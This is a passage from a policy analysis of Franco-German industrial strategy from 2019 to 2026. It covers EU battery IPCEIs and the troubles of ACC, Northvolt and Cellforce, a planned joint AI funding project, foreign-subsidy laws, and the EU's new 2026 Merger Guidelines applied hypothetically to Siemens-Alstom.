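| Approved | 9 December 2019 | 26 January 2021 |
| Coordinating state | France | Germany |
| Member states | 7 | 12 |
| Companies | 17 | 42 |
| State aid | up to €3.2 billion | up to €2.9 billion |
| Expected private investment | €5 billion | €8.8 billion |

The state aid figures are upper limits, and governments can end up paying far less. The clearest example is Automotive Cells Company (ACC), which belongs to the carmakers Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz and the energy company TotalEnergies. Germany and France promised it €1.3 billion, according to junge Welt. ACC planned three production blocks in Kaiserslautern, Germany, each with a capacity of 8 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, starting in 2025. ecomento (2021) reported that together they would supply 500,000 cars a year.

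ACC paused the project in the spring of 2024. In February 2026 the Italian metalworkers' union UILM announced that ACC had "definitively shelved" both Kaiserslautern and a similar factory in Termoli, according to IENE's *Stellantis-Backed ACC Drops Plans for Italian, German Gigafactories, Union Says* (2026). A month later, the German government said in the Bundestag's *Hochlauf der Produktion von Batteriezellen als Schlüsseltechnologie* (2026) that, as far as it knew, ACC had not made a final decision. It also said it had paid out only €2.75 million in federal money, although federal and state authorities had approved €436.8 million. The government pays as a project reaches agreed milestones, so the failure cost federal taxpayers little, but Kaiserslautern did not get the roughly 2,000 expected jobs.

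ACC has opened its factory in northern France. The factory employs 2,500 people, and ACC hopes to make 300,000 battery modules there this year, according to Journal du Net's *A Douvrin, la gigafactory ACC espère fabriquer 300 000 modules de batteries* (2026). *ACC meldet fünf Millionen Batteriezellen made in France* (2026) reports that ACC announced its five-millionth cell made in France in October. Mantica (2026), in *ACC, nuove batterie per Mercedes*, describes a new 12.9 GWh block that will supply Mercedes from 2027. Nobody can be sure whether ACC would have built the factory with less public money.

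Other European manufacturers have done worse. Northvolt, the Swedish company that many people expected to lead the industry, announced its bankruptcy in March 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). Bundestag records show that the German company Cellforce had received about €46.6 million in public money before it stopped its cell project. The government has since started a formal process that could lead it to withdraw the grant. In its March 2026 answer, it also said that companies had abandoned projects in both battery IPCEIs across Europe. It listed ten German sites producing lithium-ion cells, but only two could make more than 1 GWh a year. The largest by far, with 8 GWh, belongs to the Chinese manufacturer CATL.

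The German government's explanation, that sales of electric cars have grown more slowly than it expected, cannot be complete. The Green members of parliament who questioned the government cited estimates by the think tank Bruegel that Europe could make 251 GWh of cells a year in September 2025, while demand had already reached about 410 GWh in 2024. The EU is a net importer of batteries, so there were customers, but many bought from foreign manufacturers.

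An IPCEI can help a company build a factory but does not give it buyers. The German government conceded that its support for electric cars does not require European cells and that it does not use public procurement to favour them. In March 2026 the Commission proposed an Industrial Accelerator Act, partly to stabilise battery manufacturing. But governments can also weaken demand. *Merz und Macron gefährden Europas Batterieindustrie* (Jendrischik, 2026) reports that T&E, which campaigns for electric transport, thinks a deal between Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron on the EU's phase-out of combustion cars endangers the battery industry. Its opposition is to be expected, but a slower phase-out would probably reduce battery sales.

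### Changing the IPCEI rules

On 16 February 2021, two years after complaining in the manifesto that IPCEIs were too complex, the ministers agreed on a joint paper for the EU's updated industrial strategy. Hansens's *France and Germany align their position in view of revision of industrial strategy update* reported that they proposed new IPCEIs in health and rules that took better account of small and medium-sized companies. They also argued that the EU's pandemic recovery fund could pay for new projects, which would have reduced the burden on national budgets. Hydrogen was another priority, according to Clean Energy Wire's *French and German economy ministers call for green EU industrial strategy*.

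The Commission adopted new IPCEI rules in November 2021. They made it easier for smaller companies to take part, as the ministers had wanted, but it is unclear how much the ministers influenced the change. The rules also normally require at least four member states, so France and Germany would usually need at least two partners for a new project. The Commission has since approved IPCEIs on hydrogen and health. Governments still find IPCEIs difficult to use, and Germany is working on further improvements through a joint forum of the Commission and the member states.

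### A second attempt at AI

The ministers had wanted to use the battery model for AI from early on. In August 2019 they announced that they would create an AI equivalent of Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments had built up together, according to Agence Europe's *Peter Altmaier and Bruno Le Maire want to create an “Airbus of artificial intelligence”*. The German government first invited companies to propose projects for an AI IPCEI more than six years later.

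French and German research organisations helped to revive the idea. In January 2025 the German research organisation Fraunhofer and the French embassy in Berlin brought together industry and government representatives, with support from Inria, France's national computer science institute. Fraunhofer's *Call for Action* (2025) described "revitalising" the two countries' AI cooperation as urgent, which suggests that the 2019 network had lost momentum. Companies then discussed their needs in workshops that led to Inria's *French-German Executive's Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence for Industry* (2026). The organisers gave it to both governments on 17 April 2026 and want the AI IPCEI to draw on its proposals.

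This time the planned sums are much larger. Bayern Innovativ's *BMWi launches AI initiative for industry* (2025) reported in December that the programme was to receive more than €1 billion. A company applying alone needs a project worth over €50 million, which is more than the public money in all three earlier Franco-German calls. The terms in the Bundesanzeiger (2025), Germany's official gazette, cover AI models and services for particular industries and ways to cut data centres' electricity use. A follow-up notice in the Bundesanzeiger (2026) was still setting grant conditions on 27 July. There is no public sign yet that the Commission has approved the project.

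Other plans are at an earlier stage. According to Wired-Gov's *The Priorities of a New Franco-German Covenant*, a report to the two governments in October 2025 proposed a joint "AI gigafactory", a computing centre with more than 100,000 processors. The report also called for a Franco-German version of DARPA, the US defence research agency. The manifesto had wanted the European Innovation Council to fund similar high-risk research. The new proposal suggests that Europe still lacked such funding on the American scale.

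France and Germany also plan to buy European AI. The German digital ministry, BMDS, describes a partnership with the French AI company Mistral and the German software company SAP to develop software for both countries' public administrations. The software would check invoices, help officials draft budget documents and answer citizens' questions about which benefits they can claim. If the two governments buy it at scale, they will create the kind of public demand for Mistral and SAP that Germany did not create for European battery makers.

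## How the push to change the merger rules ended, 2019 to 2026

### Two ways to change the rules

Any one member state could have stopped France and Germany from changing the Merger Regulation. *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (Council of the European Union, 2004) cites Articles 83 and 308 of the old European Community Treaty as its legal basis. Article 83, now Article 103 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, lets the Council act by qualified majority, currently 55% of member states with 65% of the population. Article 308, now Article 352, requires unanimity. Because the regulation rests on both articles, an amendment needs every government's vote, including those of small states such as Ireland that were content with the law. The European Parliament must also consent, and only the Commission, which the French and German ministers wanted to overrule, can propose the change.

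The Commission can rewrite the Merger Guidelines on its own, but as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, that does not amend the regulation. The legal test stays the same, and the EU courts can annul a decision that misapplies it. The Commission could therefore adopt the longer time frame and greater attention to global competition that the ministers wanted. The manifesto's boldest proposal, a Council power to override the Commission's decisions, was the hardest to achieve because the Commission could not grant it.

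### The ministers drop the override

On 4 July 2019, less than five months after the manifesto, Altmaier and Le Maire published a second paper with the Polish minister Jadwiga Emilewicz. They no longer asked for a power to overrule the Commission. They wanted the Council to have more influence on the general direction of competition policy, but would leave decisions on individual mergers to the Commission. They still wanted new guidelines that took more account of state-backed foreign companies, and now also asked for rules on large digital platforms. Dropping the override probably made it easier for Poland to join, since few Polish companies were likely to benefit from one.

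Vestager, who stayed on as competition commissioner under the new Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, made a first concession in December 2019. She announced a review of the 1997 notice on market definition, which explained how the Commission identifies a relevant market. She presented this as an update rather than a relaxation.

In early February 2020, ministers from France, Germany and Poland, now joined by Italy, wrote to Vestager urging her to modernise the Merger Guidelines as well. The four countries had about 55% of the EU's population, which was not enough even for a qualified majority.

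The review of the notice took four years, and the European Commission published the new version in the EU's Official Journal on 22 February 2024. It covers innovation and quality as well as price, and has fuller guidance on when a market is wider than Europe. The Commission can also take account of expected changes in a market if reliable evidence shows they are likely enough to happen. This gave the ministers some of the flexibility they had asked for, but much of the new version described what officials already did. In the Siemens-Alstom case, for example, they had considered a market that covered the whole world except three countries with closed markets.

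### New laws on subsidies and market access

In the meantime the EU passed three laws against unfair foreign competition, the subject of the manifesto's third pillar. None needed unanimity, because the treaty articles on trade and the single market allow a qualified majority. That helps explain why the ministers got much further on this than on the Merger Regulation.

The manifesto had little influence on the law on screening foreign investment, because the European Parliament had approved the law five days earlier. The law created a system for governments and the Commission to share information about foreign takeovers, but each state could still choose not to screen them. In December 2025 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on a replacement that would make screening compulsory, which is closer to what the ministers had wanted.

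Reciprocity in public procurement took longer. The Commission had proposed a law in 2012, but governments argued about it and it did not come into force until August 2022. If a country shuts European companies out of its public contracts, the Commission can now have bids from that country marked down or excluded. It first did so in 2025, against Chinese suppliers of medical devices in contracts worth more than €5 million.

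The Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which has applied since July 2023, came closest to the manifesto's request to consider subsidies and state control. Companies must notify the Commission of a takeover if the EU business for sale has a turnover of at least €500 million and the companies involved have received more than €50 million from non-EU governments over three years. Bidders for public contracts worth at least €250 million have a similar duty. The Commission can then block the takeover or the contract award, or accept commitments. It used this law against CRRC's bids in Bulgaria and Lisbon.

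The ministers had wanted to make European mergers easier, but the new law only allows action against subsidised companies, as Vestager had recommended when she blocked Siemens-Alstom.

### From the Draghi report to a draft

The Merger Guidelines did not change while Vestager was in office. The decisive push came in September 2024 from Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, in a report on European competitiveness that von der Leyen had commissioned. According to the law firm De Brauw (2026), Draghi wanted merger decisions to give adequate weight to innovation, future competition, defence and resilience, and recommended updating the guidelines. He also proposed an "innovation defence", which would let companies justify a merger by showing that it would help them innovate and by committing to investments that the Commission could check afterwards.

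Draghi shared the ministers' aim, but he proposed leaving the decision with the Commission and asking the merging companies for evidence. It probably also helped his proposals that his report was not a response to one blocked merger.

Von der Leyen gave the task to Teresa Ribera, a former Spanish environment minister who succeeded Vestager in December 2024. In her mission letter to Ribera, quoted by the law firm Freshfields (2026), von der Leyen called for a competition policy "more supportive of companies scaling up in global markets". The formal review began in May 2025. The European Commission (2026) described it as the broadest review of merger policy in two decades, but said the objective of merger control remained "valid and unchanged".

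The European Commission published its draft *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* on 30 April 2026. The Commission wrote that industrial scale and global competitiveness had become increasingly important, and that it "regards positively" mergers that increase scale while maintaining effective competition in the EU. The support for scale is in line with Altmaier and Le Maire's position, but the condition that mergers maintain effective competition is not.

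*The draft EU merger assessment guidelines* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes the draft as a compromise. Some people in the EU institutions had wanted to allow mergers that created European champions, even if prices rose for European consumers. Others replied that the merger regulation obliges the Commission to prohibit anticompetitive mergers, whoever the companies' foreign rivals are. The draft did not mention European champions.

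Its main innovation was the "theory of benefit". The Commission has long had to set out a theory of harm, an explanation of how a merger would damage competition. Under the draft, the companies would answer with a similar explanation of how the merger would lead to lower prices, more investment or better products. Both sides would have to meet the same standard of evidence. The companies would still have to pass three tests:

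- The Commission must be able to verify the benefits.
- The companies could not realistically achieve them in a less harmful way.
- The benefits must outweigh the harm to consumers in the EU.

The last test is the hardest for a would-be champion to meet, because higher profits or exports count only if European customers also gain. A benefit in one market generally cannot make up for harm in another, though Clifford Chance notes exceptions for benefits that reach everyone, such as less pollution, and for markets with broadly the same customers. An earlier version of the guidelines, described in ION Analytics' *Details of EC’s draft merger guidelines emerge*, added that efficiencies were "highly unlikely" to save a merger that came close to creating a monopoly.

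The draft was also stricter in places. It covered mergers that reduce competition for workers and so push down wages. In *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines*, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb expected the Commission to challenge deals that entrench a dominant company more readily. Clifford Chance thought a material relaxation of merger control unlikely, but expected the Commission to clear some mergers that companies would previously have abandoned at the planning stage. Some member states worried about any loosening, according to the law firm BLOMSTEIN (2026).

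### The final guidelines

The Commission adopted the new Merger Guidelines on 7 December 2026. They apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027 and replace the 2004 guidelines on mergers between competitors and the 2008 guidelines on other mergers. The main elements listed in EUbusiness's *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) closely match those in the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines* (2026), which announced the draft.

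The final text gives practical guidance on when growth through a merger helps competition and how to tell such growth apart from harmful market power. It covers effects on innovation and investment in detail, and allows for efficiencies that take longer to appear. The ministers had asked for this longer view, though it can count against a merger as well as for it. For the first time, the text also covers "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a small one to shut down a future competitor.

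Resilience (the ability to keep supplying customers through a serious shock) and sustainability now count as competitive factors where relevant. Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reported that the EU's top competition official had promised to clarify in the draft how environmental resilience could help a deal win approval.

The "Innovation Shield" is for deals the Commission considers harmless that involve research projects and innovative start-ups. In an example Clifford Chance gives from the April draft, one company's research project overlaps with the other's existing business. The Commission would not normally block the deal if the two companies' combined market share was below 40% and at least three other companies had independent research projects. It would also let the deal through if the target was a start-up and the buyer was not the largest company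 in the market. This would help investors who want to sell a start-up, and it addresses Altmaier's complaint about German start-ups coming under American ownership more directly than the manifesto's merger proposals did.

Von der Leyen said the guidelines would help European companies "achieve the scale they need to become global champions". Ribera, however, warned against reading the reform as a blank cheque for oligopolies or monopolies, according to El Español's *Bruselas relaja el control de fusiones para crear 'campeones europeos'* (2026).

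They had differed in the same way in April, when von der Leyen spoke of a fiercely competitive global economy and Ribera of an "unchanged" purpose, as Cleary Gottlieb (2026) reported. Ribera's description fits the law better. The Commission can still block harmful mergers, as B.T.'s *EU åbner for større virksomhedsfusioner for at konkurrere globalt* (2026) notes, and has no legal basis for approving one just because the result would be large and European. But officials have a lot of discretion in weighing benefits against harm, and von der Leyen's view of what they should achieve may influence how they use it.

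Telecoms companies, which have wanted more mergers for years, are waiting to see how the new merger guidelines are applied. Their trade association, Connect Europe, welcomed the guidelines in *New EU Merger Guidelines must turn Europe’s competitiveness ambitions into economic reality* (2026), but said that "the real test starts now" and asked for decisions that give real weight to scale and investment.

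### What became of each proposal

| Proposal in the manifesto | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Give more weight to subsidies and state control in merger reviews | Met partly by another law, the Foreign Subsidies Regulation |
| Take more account of global and future competition, over a longer period | Largely adopted, in the 2024 notice and the 2026 Merger Guidelines |
| Amend the Merger Regulation if necessary | Dropped |
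| Consider letting the Council override the Commission | Dropped by the ministers themselves in July 2019 |
| Simplify the rules for IPCEIs | Partly adopted in 2021 |
| Explore temporary involvement of public actors in companies | No general policy, though pandemic rules let states take stakes in struggling companies |

One part of the new guidelines explains when member states may intervene in mergers that are, in EUbusiness's summary, "unproblematic from a competition perspective". As before, a government can only block such a deal or attach conditions to it. This power is almost the opposite of the override, because a government cannot use it to revive a merger that the Commission has prohibited.

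The guidance is more likely to restrain governments than to help them. According to Clifford Chance, the Commission's April draft expected strong justification from any government that acted against a buyer from another member state. The Commission had already enforced this rule in 2022, when it found that Hungary had broken EU law by vetoing an Austrian insurer's purchase of Aegon's Hungarian subsidiaries. Governments that block cross-border mergers stop European companies from growing, so restraining them may help some potential champions more than an override would have.

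### Siemens-Alstom under the new guidelines

Clifford Chance thought in April that the Commission would probably not have allowed Siemens and Alstom to merge under these guidelines. The findings of 2019 support that view, assuming the final text keeps the draft's approach.

The market shares would still be the first problem, because the draft kept shares and concentration among the main signs of market power. A more global view would not have helped much, since the companies had most of the orders for very high-speed trains even in the open part of the world market. The Commission could also still use the tender records as evidence of how closely they competed. The draft welcomed mergers of complementary businesses from different member states, but only if they did not overlap significantly.

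The time frame for new competitors to enter the market would change most. The draft allowed more than the old two years where the industry justified it, so the Commission would no longer automatically dismiss competition from CRRC because of when customers expected it to arrive. The companies would still have to show that CRRC was likely to enter and would be strong enough to keep prices down, which the Commission had doubted even over ten years.

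Siemens and Alstom could now make a better argument about efficiencies than they did in 2019. They could say that savings in fixed costs, which counted for little then, would pay for research that neither company could afford alone, and that railways would benefit later.

They would need much better evidence than their rough 2019 estimate. They would also have to explain why the research required a merger when Siemens was already developing a successor to the Velaro by itself.

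Late benefits also have to be larger than early harm, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the merger costs railways an amount *h* every year from the start and brings them a benefit *b* every year after a delay of *T* years. Over *N* years, ignoring interest, the benefit covers the harm only if

*b* × (*N* − *T*) ≥ *h* × *N*.

If *N* is 30 years, roughly the life of a train, and the benefits take ten years to arrive, *b* must be at least one and a half times *h*, and higher still with interest. The Commission did not prescribe a formula like this in the draft, and Clifford Chance complained that the draft largely glossed over how to compare benefits and harms that arise at different times. Officials would therefore have more discretion to approve or reject a merger with late benefits.

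The companies might argue on grounds of resilience that Europe needs a train maker strong enough to survive Chinese competition. But the Commission described diverse supply chains as part of resilience, and the merger would have left railways with one large supplier instead of two. The British monopoly on interlocking equipment is the kind of dependence a resilience test should identify. Because Britain has left the EU, its own competition authority would now judge that part of the deal.

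The Innovation Shield would not apply, because neither company is a start-up and the merger involved much more than buying a research project. The remedies would probably still fail, because the new guidelines do not replace the Commission's separate notice on remedies and the Velaro package would be as incomplete as it was in 2019.

A merger with smaller overlaps would have better prospects. Clifford Chance thinks the new guidance could help where global competition is more likely to arrive and the companies can show a benefit for European customers, such as more bargaining power when they buy scarce materials. Companies that want to make this argument will have to prepare the evidence early.
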